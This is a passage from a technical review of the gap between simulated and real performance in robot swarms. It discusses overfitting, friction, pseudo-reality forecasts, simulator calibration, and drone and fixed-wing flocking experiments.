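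If more freedom always meant more overfitting, the larger networks in the study should have done worse on the robots than the smaller ones, but there was no clear difference between them. The smaller networks connected their inputs directly to their outputs and had 50 weights. The larger ones had an extra layer in between and, by the dimensions the team gives, about 350 weights. Perhaps 50 weights are already enough for a network to overfit to the simulator. Testing this would require varying the freedom of one design method in small steps while keeping everything else fixed.

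Under the overfitting explanation, simulator errors are still partly responsible for a large drop in performance, because the drop requires both an error in the simulator and a controller that depends on it. The random walk results show only that the errors were too small to affect a controller that had not been optimized in the simulator.

### Friction, uneven robots and crowding

Hasselmann and colleagues suggest two physical causes for the gap between simulation and reality. The first is friction, because simulated robots slip past each other and along the walls, while real ones get stuck more easily. The second is variation among the e-pucks. The simulated robots were identical and moved in orderly circles. Some real robots moved in similar circles, but others followed squashed, irregular ones, probably because their sensors and motors differed slightly. This was easiest to see in the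 foraging and directional gate missions, where the real robots never formed the smooth common flow seen in simulation.

Both problems got worse where robots crowded together. Friction between robots matters only when they touch, and the number of pairs that could touch grows much faster than the number of robots, from 10 pairs with five robots to 190 with twenty. A stuck robot also gets in the way of the next one. Uneven robots do more harm in a crowd because a robot that drifts to the left, for example, cuts across its neighbours' paths, and each of them responds.

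A successful controller brings the robots close together, even though twenty e-pucks cover less than 2% of the arena floor. Three of the missions reward robots for gathering in one place, and the other two send them all through the same nest or gate. The simulator is least accurate when robots are close together.

Researchers could correct the friction in the simulator and start again. Hasselmann and colleagues support better simulators in general but are wary of this kind of correction, because one based on these controllers and missions might not help with others. It also requires tests on real robots and a person to interpret them, both of which automatic off-line design is supposed to avoid.

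### The same program at a different speed

Some mismatches come from how a program measures time, rather than from evolution or overfitting. The "Fireworks" cycle of Imran and colleagues took longer on their flying robots than on their large wheeled ones because the program counted control steps. The step rates differed by a factor of 3.57 and the cycle times by a factor of 3.55, so the step rate explains almost all of the difference. A developer can avoid this by having the program measure time in seconds.

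The robots' bodies affected their movement in other ways. In Fireworks, the wheeled robots moved in straight lines out from the centre and back, while the flying robots moved in loops and rarely returned the way they had come. In a third behaviour, where robots keep a set distance from their neighbours, the large robots formed a slowly drifting grid, the tabletop robots stood almost still, and the flying robots never settled.

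Imran and colleagues nevertheless count Fireworks as transferred to all three kinds of robot, because an observer can recover the intended pattern from the recorded paths, whatever its size, speed or timing. This criterion suits a stage performance, but if the task score were the number of items delivered in 500 seconds, a swarm that took three and a half times as long over each cycle would have failed. The study also compares robots with other robots and gives no simulated scores, so it shows how much a robot's body can change a behaviour but does not measure the reality gap.

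Two standard measures, polarisation and milling order (rotation round the centre of the group), failed to detect the Fireworks pattern. Four to six robots can have a polarisation of about 0.4 by chance alone, so Imran and colleagues compared each recording with 200 scrambled copies of itself. Neither measure exceeded the range found in the copies.

They then used a radial index:

ψ = average of cos 2α

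Here α is the angle between a robot's heading and the direction straight out from the centre of the group. A robot moving outwards has α = 0°, and one moving inwards has α = 180°. In both cases cos 2α is 1, so the burst and the return add up instead of cancelling. A robot moving round the centre has α = 90° and contributes −1. Fireworks averaged +0.57 on the large robots, +0.65 on the tabletop ones and only +0.16 on the flying ones. The index detected the pattern in eight of the nine recordings. It works because the researchers already knew what the swarm was supposed to do, and a different behaviour would need a different index.

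### A safety layer that the simulation left out

In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained controllers to copy demonstrations. Half came from a person steering a simulated swarm, and half from controllers already trained by a computer. One network controls the robots, and a second learns to distinguish their behaviour from the demonstrations. The first receives a reward whenever the second fails to tell them apart.

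Kraus and Kuckling then put the controllers on three TurtleBot 4 robots. To prevent damage, they added a safety layer that overrides the controller when a collision seems likely and turns the robot on the spot until the way is clear. The simulation had no such layer. In the aggregation mission, where the robots have to gather, the real robots stopped farther apart than the simulated ones, which could touch. In the mission that rewards full speed, the real robots kept slowing down to turn away from possible collisions.

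In one mission the real robots did better than the simulated ones. They had to keep an average speed of 0.1 metres per second, but the controllers had learned this badly, and the robots stopped and started at random. Kraus and Kuckling attribute the improvement to the safety layer. Perhaps its interruptions brought the average speed closer to the target by luck, which would not be evidence that the controller was good. The formula |J_sim − J_real| gives the same performance gap for a gain as for a loss of equal size, so it helps to report which score was higher.

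Besides the safety layer, the simulated and real experiments differed in arena size, decision rate and number of runs. The simulated arena measured 4 by 4 metres and the real one 2 by 4, so each real robot had half as much room and probably met walls and neighbours more often. The simulated robots chose a new action once a second and the real ones ten times a second. At the top speed of 0.31 metres per second, a simulated robot travelled 31 centimetres between decisions and a real one about 3. Each controller had only one run on the real robots, compared with five in simulation. Kraus and Kuckling think their controllers might transfer well if the simulation included the safety layer. This is plausible, because the layer had no significant effect in the two missions where the robots seldom met. But they report no runs on real robots without the layer, which would test this directly.

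### A circle that broke with seven robots

A controller can also transfer for one behaviour but not another on the same hardware. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* used robots with a camera that reports only whether another robot is in view. To form a circle, each robot drives forward at 0.25 metres per second, turning one way when it sees another robot and the other way when it doesn't. The simulation predicted a stable circle with six or seven robots. Six real robots formed one, but the circle formed by seven gradually broke apart.

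To spread out evenly, a robot turns on the spot until it sees another one and then backs away. Eight real robots did this in every trial.

The difference probably arises because spreading out tolerates more error than circling. In a circle, each robot has to see the next one at the right time, and a missed sighting turns it the wrong way. When robots are spreading out, a missed sighting has only a brief effect before the next sighting corrects it. The simulations hinted at this difference, because circling appeared only in a narrow band of combinations of group size and camera angle, while spreading out appeared at every speed and turning rate in the study. A developer might therefore trust a behaviour more if it persists through large changes of settings in simulation, although two behaviours are weak evidence for a rule.

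The standard of success was also stricter in simulation. A simulated circle counted as a success only if the farthest robot's distance from the centre exceeded the nearest robot's by less than 1%. In a circle of half-metre radius, that is a difference of 5 millimetres between robots that are 19 centimetres long. The paper gives no equivalent threshold for the real circles.

### Videos without real scores

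Robot trials do not always produce comparable numbers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, describe PhySwarm, a system that treats a swarm as a fluid whose density changes as robots move, spread out and switch roles. They tested it on foraging, on passing through a narrow corridor in formation, and on search and rescue. They provide a video of real robots for each task, but the main text gives no real-robot scores to compare with the simulated ones. The videos can show that the behaviours are possible on e-pucks, but not how much performance the swarm lost outside simulation.

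Jin and colleagues used eight e-pucks in a 3 by 1 metre arena for their real trials. In simulation, they used up to 48 robots in an arena of the same size, or 16 per square metre. That is six times the density of their real trials and four times the density in the arena of Hasselmann and colleagues, where crowding had already made the simulation less accurate. Jin and colleagues also tested robot failures only in simulation, so their experiments don't show whether PhySwarm copes with large groups or broken robots on real e-pucks.

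PhySwarm estimates density from the positions of individual robots, and Jin and colleagues warn that the estimate may become unreliable in very small swarms, which is a concern because the real group was small. Their real robots also had a safety layer to prevent collisions, so even a measured difference from simulation would have had more than one possible cause.

### What a small arena leaves out

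The wheeled robots in these studies drove on flat indoor floors, where every wheel keeps its grip, so the trials don't show what happens when one robot is on a slope and its neighbour is in wet grass. Such differences in terrain could make identical robots behave as differently from each other as badly matched ones do.

The groups were also small, from three TurtleBots to twenty e-pucks, and the results cannot safely be extrapolated to larger groups. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, adding one robot was enough to break the circle.

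Most runs were also short. Hasselmann and colleagues' runs lasted two or three minutes, and Kraus and Kuckling's demonstrations lasted 51 seconds. A swarm can pass a test this short even if the circle it forms would slowly break up afterwards, or if it would fail when its batteries run low or its sensors get dirty.

Tracking cameras make the scores reliable but also limit what the scores can be used for. In XOR-aggregation, the score depends on which patch holds the majority of the robots at every moment. An overhead camera can supply that information, but few work sites have one. The camera also affected the arena, because the team had to put a red filter over the lamp to keep it from dazzling the camera. The e-pucks never received the camera's data and relied on their own sensors, whereas Imran and colleagues' robots depended on outside equipment to know where they were. Their tabletop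 robots read their positions from a projector, and their other robots used radio beacons around the room, which took up to four hours to install and calibrate. Their results provide little evidence of how a swarm would perform somewhere without such equipment.

A failure in an arena is usually more informative than a success, because conditions there are so favourable. A network that cannot gather twenty robots on a flat, well-lit floor is unlikely to manage it in a field. But some causes of failure are specific to the arena. Drones in the open have no walls to get stuck against and are supposed never to touch each other, so small differences between individual drones are likely to matter more than friction.

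## Whether simulation can be made to predict the real swarm

Trials on real robots are slow and expensive, so developers would like to know beforehand which controllers will fail outside the simulator. Most rely on the controller's score in the design model, the simulation in which they developed it. They could also run the controller in a pseudo-reality, a second simulation that deliberately differs from the design model. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) tested both kinds of prediction on 1,021 controllers from 18 design methods and 45 missions. The controllers and their scores on real e-pucks came from seven earlier studies.

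### Rank inversion and three measures of a forecast

A simulated score can be far too high and still be useful, as long as the controller that does better in simulation also does better on the robots. A rank inversion occurs when controller A beats controller B in simulation but B beats A on real robots. Here are made-up scores for three controllers, in items delivered in 500 seconds:

| Controller | Design model | Pseudo-reality | Real robots |
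|---|---|---|---|
| A (neural network) | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| B (ready-made behaviours) | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| C (neural network) | 22 | 9 | 4 |

A developer who trusts the design model will choose A over B and get a swarm that delivers 5 items instead of 12.

Ligot and Birattari use three measures of how good a forecast is. The error is the squared relative difference between the predicted and the real score:

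error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

For controller A, the error is ((20 − 5)/5)² = 9 in the design model and 0.36 in the pseudo-reality. An error of 1.0 can mean that the simulated score was twice the real one.

The correct-choice measure applies to pairs of controllers. It is 1 if the forecast picks the controller that did better on the robots and 0 if it picks the other, so guessing averages about 0.5.

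Regret is the share of the better controller's real score that a developer loses by following the forecast:

regret = (better real score − real score of the chosen controller) / better real score

Choosing A over B gives a regret of (12 − 5)/12 = 0.58. A correct choice gives 0.

In the example, the pseudo-reality ranks A and B correctly. It doesn't help with A and C, because C does better than A in both simulations, although A did slightly better on the robots. The error for C still falls from about 20 to 1.6, so score estimates can become much more accurate without correcting the choice.

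Rank inversions also happen in practice. In an experiment that Ligot and Birattari describe, EvoStick's neural networks outperformed the controllers from Vanilla, a forerunner of Chocolate, in simulation but did worse on twenty e-pucks. Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, produced an inversion entirely in simulation. They designed controllers for e-pucks and for Mercators, which have equivalent sensors but are about three times as large, then swapped them. EvoStick's controllers did better than Chocolate's on the robots they were designed for, but worse after the swap.

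The type of robot also mattered. With EvoStick's controllers, e-pucks did better than Mercators in simulation but worse in reality. Kegeleirs and colleagues had not expected this, and they call their study preliminary. Each group had only three robots, but the result suggests that a gap measured on one type of robot may not apply to another.

### Results for 1,021 controllers

All the models that Ligot and Birattari compared run in the same simulator and differ only in five noise settings. In earlier work, they had found the settings for their fixed pseudo-reality by trial and error, stopping at the first ones that reproduced the inversion between EvoStick and Vanilla. This pseudo-reality has three times as much noise on the wheels as the design model and eighteen times as much on the light sensors. Light readings run from 0 to 1 and the added error can reach 0.9 in either direction, so a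 single reading is nearly useless. The chance that a robot fails to locate a neighbour rises from 85% to 90%, while the settings for the obstacle and floor sensors stay the same. Ligot and Birattari also tested each controller in a random pseudo-reality, with all five settings drawn from fixed ranges.

| Forecast from | Median error | Correct choice | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
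| Fixed pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Random pseudo-reality | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Taking square roots of the errors gives a typical forecast error of 100% of the real score for the design model, about 51% for the fixed pseudo-reality and 64% for the random one.

The fixed pseudo-reality barely improved the choice between controllers. Over 43,520 pairs, a developer who followed the design model would have picked the better controller 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The fixed pseudo-reality raised this to 54%. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not help much in deciding which swarm to deploy. A wrong choice lost nearly half of the better controller's score on average, whichever simulation the forecast came from. This figure is the regret divided by the share of wrong choices.

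The median errors for different kinds of controller show where the better estimates came from:

| Controllers | Design model | Fixed pseudo-reality | Random pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | almost 26 | 1.0 | 1.58 |
| Modular (built from ready-made parts) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Human-made | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

An error of almost 26 means the simulated score was about six times the real one. For the other two groups, the design model was typically off by around 30%, and switching to a pseudo-reality made a negligible difference. The human-made group includes a random walk, whose performance can't drop much outside simulation, so the group's figures may be slightly too favourable to human designers.

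The extra noise in the pseudo-realities lowered the scores of fragile controllers most, as a pseudo-reality is meant to do. Noise that lowered every score alike could also have improved the forecasts for the networks, because their simulated scores were far too high. But it should then have made the forecasts for modular and human-made controllers worse, and those forecasts did not get worse.

### Why the choice hardly improved

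Simulation was better at choosing between two controllers when they came from different families, for example a neural network and a modular controller. For these pairs, the fixed pseudo-reality led to the right choice 67% of the time, the random one 60% and the design model 51%. For pairs from the same family, the figures were 46%, 45% and 45%. A pseudo-reality can therefore help a developer avoid a fragile type of controller, but it is little use for finding the best controller of a given type.

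The 67% is less impressive than it looks because the networks in this dataset generally did badly on the robots. A developer could also have beaten the design model with a simple rule, such as never choosing a network over a modular controller. A comparison with that rule would show how much the pseudo-reality adds.

Chance may explain some of the wrong choices within a family. Most of the controllers had only one run on real robots, and if two controllers are about equally good, a single run of each can easily put them in the wrong order, which no simulation could predict. Repeating the real runs would show how much of the problem comes from the forecasts.

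Simulation can rank alternatives well in easier conditions. In *Towards a methodology for describing the relationship between simulation and reality*, Schneider, Sklar and colleagues had three robots visit eight points in an arena and compared four ways of dividing the points among them, using 144 real runs and 720 simulated ones. The real robots always took longer, and the ranges of real and simulated times did not overlap. Yet the four methods ranked in the same order in simulation and reality for planning time, time to finish and distance travelled. For idle time, delays and near collisions, no method's rank differed by more than one place.

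Two things made prediction easier in this case. The researchers were comparing a few methods of allocating tasks, not controllers that a search had fitted to the simulator. The real robots also got their positions from overhead cameras through a central server, so the group was not strictly a swarm. Even so, simulation ranked the methods less reliably on some measures, including delays and near collisions, which depend on robots getting in each other's way.

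Ligot and Birattari suggest using pseudo-realities to discard weak candidates early, or to stop a search once it begins to overfit. They do not expect simulation to replace robot trials. Kuckling's *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023) also calls for testing every automatic design method on real robots, because the reality gap affects some methods more than others.

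### Designing controllers with more noise

If noisier simulations predict real scores better, developers might benefit from designing controllers in them from the start. The idea of closing the gap with noise goes back to 1995, when Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, built a detailed simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They evolved controllers with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the robot, and with far more. According to Schneider and colleagues, only the controllers evolved with the measured amount worked on the real robot. With too much noise, a controller may learn to ignore a useful sensor.

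In 1997 Jakobi proposed "minimal" simulations, which model only what the robot needs for its task and use noise to vary everything else from run to run, so that the controller can't come to depend on it. But noise protects only against errors in the features it varies, which may be why it did not protect the neural networks in the indoor experiments.

Ligot and Birattari tested the effect of designing with heavier noise. They used Chocolate and EvoStick to design controllers for two missions, in both the usual model and the fixed pseudo-reality, and ran all 80 controllers on twenty e-pucks. Chocolate's controllers scored 29% lower on the robots than in simulation when designed in the usual model, and 25% lower when designed in the pseudo-reality. EvoStick's scored 81% and 86% lower. The differences between the two models are within the margin of error, and designing in the pseudo-reality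 did not improve the scores on the robots.

The pseudo-reality was therefore better for testing these controllers but not for designing them. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a search run in the pseudo-reality can overfit to it too.

Randomised models are meant to get round this by testing each controller in many simulations instead of one. Ligot and Birattari used them for forecasting. With 50 random noise settings per controller instead of one, the median error fell from 0.41 to about 0.30 and the share of correct choices rose from 0.51 to 0.53. Using 500 settings was no better. The distance between a random model's settings and those of the design model was almost uncorrelated with the forecast (correlations between −0.02 and 0.03), so there is no obvious rule for how different a pseudo-reality should be.

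These results don't show whether controllers designed across many random models would transfer better. All the models had the same physics apart from their noise, so randomising friction or the robots' shape would be a stronger test. Ligot and Birattari themselves suggest going beyond noise.

### Making the simulation harsher than reality

Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, propose a simulation in which the robots are worse than the real ones in every respect. They hope that a behaviour that forms under those conditions will form at least as easily on real robots. If so, the simulator can be crude, as long as it underestimates the real robots.

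Vega and colleagues' example was milling, in which robots drive round in a circle. They used two-wheeled robots called Flockbots and first measured the real robots' speed, turning and sensing. Three Flockbots set to drive at 25 millimetres per second averaged between 21.5 and 22.3. The team gave the simulated robots a wider spread of speeds and a smaller field of view, then tried many speeds and turning rates in simulation and mapped which combinations produced a circle. They chose a setting in the middle of the successful region, with nine robots at 0.15 metres per second, and the real robots formed a circle on the first attempt.

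Of nine real runs at different settings, five matched the simulation. In the other four, the real robots milled more easily than the simulated ones. The dangerous mismatch, success in simulation but failure on the robots, never occurred. That is encouraging, but nine runs are few, and the researchers judged the quality of the simulated circles by eye. The simulated robots also started in a favourable arrangement, spread out and facing away from the centre. Robots that started too close together collided, while widely scattered ones could circle alone without ever seeing another robot.

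In a swarm, it is also hard to know which changes to a simulation make the task harder. For a single robot, a worse sensor normally does. But Virágh and colleagues found that noise can reduce oscillations caused by delay, and in the models of Holubec and Cichos a short delay promotes order. A developer who adds noise or delay as a precaution may therefore make a group look steadier than it is. Vega and colleagues require that every path a real robot can take should also be possible in simulation, but this requirement applies to one robot at a time and does not guarantee anything about the group.

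Failure in a harsh simulation is weak evidence too. Before turning to the Flockbots, Vega and colleagues had tried the process on small airships and another wheeled robot, found no milling in simulation, and concluded that the real robots could never have milled. Their own results undermine this conclusion, because Flockbots milled at settings where the simulated robots could not. Success in a harsh simulation can give a developer some confidence, but requiring it will also rule out robots that might have worked.

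### Calibrating the simulator on real robots

A developer can also go back and forth between robots and simulator, which Vega and colleagues call the reality-to-simulation-to-reality process. The developer first takes measurements on real robots and puts them into a simple simulator, then looks for useful behaviours there and tries them on the robots. When the results differ, the developer changes either the simulator or the robots, whichever is cheaper.

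Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) used this process in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* with eight small robots that cost about 80 dollars each. Each robot senses only whether another robot is straight ahead, and its controller consists of four numbers: a speed and a turning rate for when it sees one, and another pair for when it doesn't. The researchers had a computer search for controllers whose group behaviour looked different from any it had already found, without specifying a target behaviour.

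Several of the changes were to the robots. Collisions had been jamming the wheels, so the team printed a bumper for each robot instead of modelling the jams. The original sensor missed half of the other robots at 25 centimetres, so the team replaced it with one that reached two metres. The team also moved the wheel-rotation sensors, which had been giving frequent errors.

The team also changed the simulation. The robots could drive at 20 centimetres per second, but their sensing was reliable only up to 9, so the team set 9 as the limit. Simulated robots had been sliding past each other and along walls without friction. The team staged collisions between real robots and adjusted the friction until the simulated collisions looked like the real ones.

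The searches in the calibrated simulator produced 30 controllers with a recognisable group behaviour. Without any changes, 20 of them worked on the real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. Three searches in the default simulator produced 18 such controllers, of which four worked at the first attempt and five within three. The team ran two versions of the search in the calibrated simulator but only one of them in the default simulator. That version produced 15 of the 30 controllers from the calibrated simulator, and all 15 worked within three attempts.

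The failures show how a search can find behaviours that depend on a simulator's errors. In the default simulator, the search found robots that followed the walls and others that milled in a loose crowd. Neither behaviour worked in reality, because wall-following depended on frictionless walls and loose milling depended on robots slipping past each other after a head-on collision. When the simulator included friction, the search no longer found either behaviour. The indoor experiments of Hasselmann and colleagues also pointed to friction as a likely cause of lost performance.

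This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but it has limits. Calibration changed friction, top speed and robot shape together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some of the default controllers may have failed simply because they drove the robots too fast for the sensor. Success required the expected pattern to appear but set no minimum task score, and a pattern that appeared in one of three attempts counted among the 27. The first-attempt figure of 20 out of 30 is a better guide to jobs that allow only one attempt. The three behaviours that worked (gathering, spreading out and circling) were simple. A developer would also have to repeat some of the measurements for a new robot or floor.

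### The cost of exact physics

A little realism about friction helps a lot, but Mattson and colleagues rejected a fully realistic simulator because their search has to evaluate thousands of controllers, each over hundreds of time steps, and precise physics would slow down every step. Vega and colleagues add that such a simulator is laborious to maintain, since even a small change to the robots means updating it and validating it again.

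In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that money would not solve the problem. The paths of robots in a swarm are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until the simulated and real robots are in quite different places. They would rather have a simulator that gives 80% of the value for 20% of the cost, and use it to decide which real experiments to run. Only five of nine real runs in their own test matched the simulation, but they still consider its map of likely behaviours much better than starting with no guidance.

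Speed is the weaker part of this argument, because only the search needs to be fast. Each of Mattson's searches tried 5,000 controllers and kept ten. A simulator 500 times slower could test those ten in the same computing time as the whole search, and if it modelled friction correctly, it would show that wall-following was an artifact of the fast simulator. The slower simulator could not recover good controllers that the search had missed, so the fast one would still have to be roughly right.

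Developers seldom need to know where each robot will be after a few minutes, which chaos makes impossible to predict. Two swarms can follow different paths and still form the same circle or deliver a similar number of items. For this reason, Mattson and colleagues compared only the behaviour of the group. Chaos matters more near a critical region, where small differences can change what the whole group does. The five matches out of nine came from a deliberately crude simulator, so a more detailed one might have done better.

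Ligot and Birattari's experiment with 80 controllers is weak evidence of what exact physics would achieve, because their pseudo-reality had more noise than the design model but no better physics. The earlier *Simulate Less, Expect More* accepts that a detailed simulator makes sense for a robot whose design rarely changes. A company that sells the same drone for years can therefore justify one more easily than a laboratory that rebuilds its robots every few months.

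### The gap as a distance between sets of scores

A simulator can predict the average score correctly and still be misleading, because real results often vary more than simulated ones. Suppose a swarm delivers 10 items in each of four simulated runs, but 4, 8, 12 and 16 items in four real runs. Both averages are 10, so the performance gap |J_sim − J_real| is zero, even though the swarm delivered less than half the predicted number in one real run.

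The Wasserstein distance takes this spread into account. For two equally long lists of scores, it is the average difference between scores paired in order, the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next and so on. In the example, the differences are 6, 2, 2 and 6, so the distance is 4 items.

Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, used this measure in an experiment with a robotic fish. The robot, a printed guppy pulled along by a magnet below the tank, had to lead a live guppy to a series of places. The team trained it in simulation against four models of guppy behavior, which gave four controllers. They then tested each controller with live fish in 18 trials of 15 minutes, and the score was the number of places the fish reached.

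| Model of the fish in training | Distance between simulated and real scores |
|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 51.3 |
| Turns away, aligns or approaches, depending on distance | 34.9 |
| Moves under "social forces" | 29.9 |
| Neural network trained on recordings of guppies | 7.8 |

For comparison, the team also ran the controllers entirely in simulation. The distance was at most 1.22 when a controller was run with the same model again, and between 7.9 and 47.5 when it was run with a different one. Even the best model was therefore about as far from live fish as the two most similar models in these tests were from each other.

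The live fish varied far more than the simulated ones. With the simplest model, simulated fish took an average of 14.8 seconds to reach each place (standard deviation 1.1), while live fish took 52.1 seconds (standard deviation 82.7). Hocke and colleagues conclude that a model should represent a range of individuals instead of one average fish. The same advice could apply to robots, since the real e-pucks in the indoor experiments differed from one another but were simulated as identical.

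The experiment used one robot and one fish rather than a swarm, and most of this gap came from the animal, not from motors or friction. But the measure would work for any swarm with a task score. It is in the units of that score, so a distance of 8 deliveries cannot be compared with a distance of 8 collisions. A small value can also be a coincidence. For instance, the simplest model did well on one secondary measure, the change in distance between robot and fish, only because its controller rushed to the goal and waited there. Hocke and colleagues guarded against this by comparing nine other measures as well.

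Estimating the Wasserstein distance also takes many real runs, because the spread of scores is hard to judge from only a few. Hocke and colleagues had 18 trials per controller, whereas most of the controllers in Ligot and Birattari's dataset had run on real robots only once.

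## Outdoor experiments with drones and boats

Most outdoor studies show that a swarm worked, but few report both simulated and real scores for the same settings. Verdoucq and colleagues report both for their ten quadcopters. The real and simulated drones ran the same controller with the same settings, so any difference in the results comes from what the simulation left out or from how the team ran the two kinds of test.

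### Two gains and a map of their effects

Each drone in this swarm responds to only two neighbours, the two that influence it most at that moment. For each of them, it adds up two turns:

change of course = alignment gain × (turn towards the neighbour's heading) + attraction gain × (turn towards the neighbour's position)

Both turns also depend on distance. Attraction becomes repulsion when the neighbour is closer than 6.5 metres, and this repulsion is the controller's only collision avoidance.

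All the flights used an attraction gain of 0.5. With that setting, if a neighbour is 10 metres directly to one side of a drone and flying at right angles to it, the formulas make the turns from attraction and alignment equally strong at an alignment gain of about 0.08. At an alignment gain of 0.025, attraction is about three times as strong as alignment, and the drones bunch together but fly in different directions. At 0.4, alignment is about five times as strong, and the drones fly in the same direction.

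The team mapped these effects in a phase diagram, a chart with one gain on each axis. For every pair of gains, they simulated ten flights of five minutes and plotted the average polarisation. One part of the chart shows a compact but disordered cluster, which the team calls "swarming", and another shows an aligned formation, which it calls "schooling". If both gains are very low, the drones drift apart. The team limited the alignment gain to 0.4 and the attraction gain to 0.8, because stronger turns tend to push the commands to their limits and can make the drones oscillate.

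To locate the critical region between cluster and formation, the team looked for the largest fluctuations in polarisation, P:

χ = N · (average of P² − square of the average P)

Ten drones that hold a steady polarisation of 0.5 have a χ of 0, while ten that spend half their time at 0.9 and half at 0.1 have the same average polarisation but a χ of 1.6.

Outdoors, the team tested a single slice of this chart, with attraction fixed at 0.5. The alignment gain rose from 0.025 to 0.4 in steps of 0.025, one step a minute. That makes 16 values in 16 minutes, about as long as a battery lasts. In simulation, polarisation stopped rising at a gain of 0.1, and the critical region was 0.05 to 0.075. In the field it was 0.1 to 0.2. (An earlier passage of the paper seems to put the simulated region at 0.1 to 0.2 as well, but the detailed results and the later simulations use the lower range.)

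### What the simulated setting would have given

A designer who trusted the simulation would have chosen a gain of 0.1 for a steady formation, because it was the lowest gain with full alignment. Outdoors, the critical region runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so that gain is only at its lower edge. For a swarm that reacts quickly, the designer would have chosen about 0.06, which is in the simulation's critical region, and got a disordered cluster outdoors.

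A larger swarm would probably have made the error worse. In simulation, twenty drones needed about twice the alignment gain of ten, which is surprising because each drone still responds to only two neighbours. The team did not fly twenty drones, but if the doubling also holds outdoors, their critical region would be about 0.2 to 0.4, and a gain of 0.1 would be far too low. The team was unwilling to use a gain above 0.4, so a swarm of forty might need a different controller rather than a higher gain.

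A gain far above the transition, such as 0.4, is the obvious precaution for ten drones, but a strongly aligned flock is slow to return to a loose arrangement. This matters if the flock has to stop travelling and start searching. In a separate outdoor test, the team switched the gain between 0.075 and 0.4 every minute. The drones took about 5 seconds to line up after each increase and about 15 seconds to loosen after each decrease.

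### Possible causes of the shift

Verdoucq and colleagues attribute most of the shift to the simple drone model, which lets a simulated drone change its velocity instantly, while a real quadcopter has to tilt and build up speed. They also fitted the model to flights made up of straight segments, although drones align by turning. They attribute the greater scatter in the outdoor data to communication latency, transmission errors and wind, and the outlier at a gain of 0.175, inside the critical region, to the small number of flights.

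Besides adding scatter, wind could have raised the gain that the drones needed, because noise works against alignment in flocking models. The effect of latency is harder to judge, because short delays promote order in some models and long ones destroy it. The controller received the drones' positions only once a second, so its data could be nearly a second old even before any radio delay.

The test procedure may also have contributed. The outdoor gain rose in steps during a flight, so the drones began each minute in the state left by the previous, weaker gain. The simulated runs were independent and lasted five minutes at each value. This effect is probably small, because the drones could line up in 5 seconds after a much larger step, but groups often settle more slowly near a transition.

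Nobody yet knows how much each cause contributed. The team flew on two consecutive windy days and did not repeat the test in calm weather. Adding wind, latency and a better drone model to the simulation one at a time would also help separate the causes, and would cost much less than more flights.

### An intruder in the flock

In another set of flights, an eleventh drone repeatedly flew towards the centre of the swarm. In earlier simulations, polarisation had levelled off at a gain of about 0.1 without an intruder, but only at about 0.3 with one. A designer who tested the swarm only without an intruder would therefore have set the gain far too low, even with a perfect simulator.

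The real intruder also reduced polarisation, but less than in simulation. In one flight, with the gain at 0.225, it approached the swarm head-on. The drones turned away together, lost their common heading and recovered it within 5 or 6 seconds. In other passes, the swarm split into a higher and a lower group and came back together about 5 seconds after the intruder left. With strong alignment, the drones kept their common heading while moving out of the intruder's way.

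The team argues that a swarm can benefit from flying near the critical region. In 200 simulated attacks per condition, critical swarms opened up to let the intruder through, much as loose clusters did, and recovered faster than strongly aligned flocks. The outdoor passes were consistent with these results, but there were too few to measure recovery times precisely. The simulated advantage also appeared at gains of 0.05 to 0.075, below the critical region outdoors. Anyone who wants to use this advantage would have to find the critical region through test flights, and repeat them for a different number of drones.

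### Simulation and clear-cut cases

Simulation did better in an older experiment. In *Reynolds flocking in reality with fixed-wing robots*, Hauert, Leven and colleagues (2011) flew foam aeroplanes with an 80-centimetre wingspan at 12 metres per second. Unlike quadcopters, these planes can't stop or turn on the spot. The team wanted to know how far the planes' radios had to reach and how sharply the planes had to turn to stay together.

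They simulated many combinations of radio range and turning rate, each in ten runs of 15 minutes, and then flew three of them:

| Radio range | Fastest turn | Real planes | Spread of headings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.7 radians per second | 9 | 11° | One stable flock |
| 300 m | 0.1 radians per second | 7 | 46° | No coherent flock |
| 50 m | 0.7 radians per second | 10 | 49° | Several small flocks |

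The spread is the standard deviation over the last minute of the flight. In simulation, planes that could not turn or could not communicate had a spread of about 63°.

A rough calculation shows why two of the flocks failed. A plane turning at 0.7 radians per second flies 54 metres while it reverses direction, and one turning at 0.1 radians per second flies 377 metres. In both failed flights, this distance was longer than the radio range, so a plane that turned to follow a neighbour could lose contact before completing the turn. In the successful flight, the distance was less than a fifth of the range.

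The real results agreed well with the simulated ones, although the planes had trouble holding the slow turn and often turned even more slowly. But Hauert and colleagues flew each combination only once, and all three were far from the boundary between coherent and incoherent flocks. A simulator can predict such cases correctly even if it misplaces the boundary. Verdoucq's simulator would also have passed a test at gains of 0.025 and 0.4, where both the simulated and the real drones behaved as expected. The team found its error by testing the values in between.

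The planes also flew at fixed altitudes 10 metres apart, so that a steering mistake could not cause a collision. The experiment was therefore a good test of whether the flock stayed together, but it did not test whether the planes could avoid each other.

### Delay, spacing and speed

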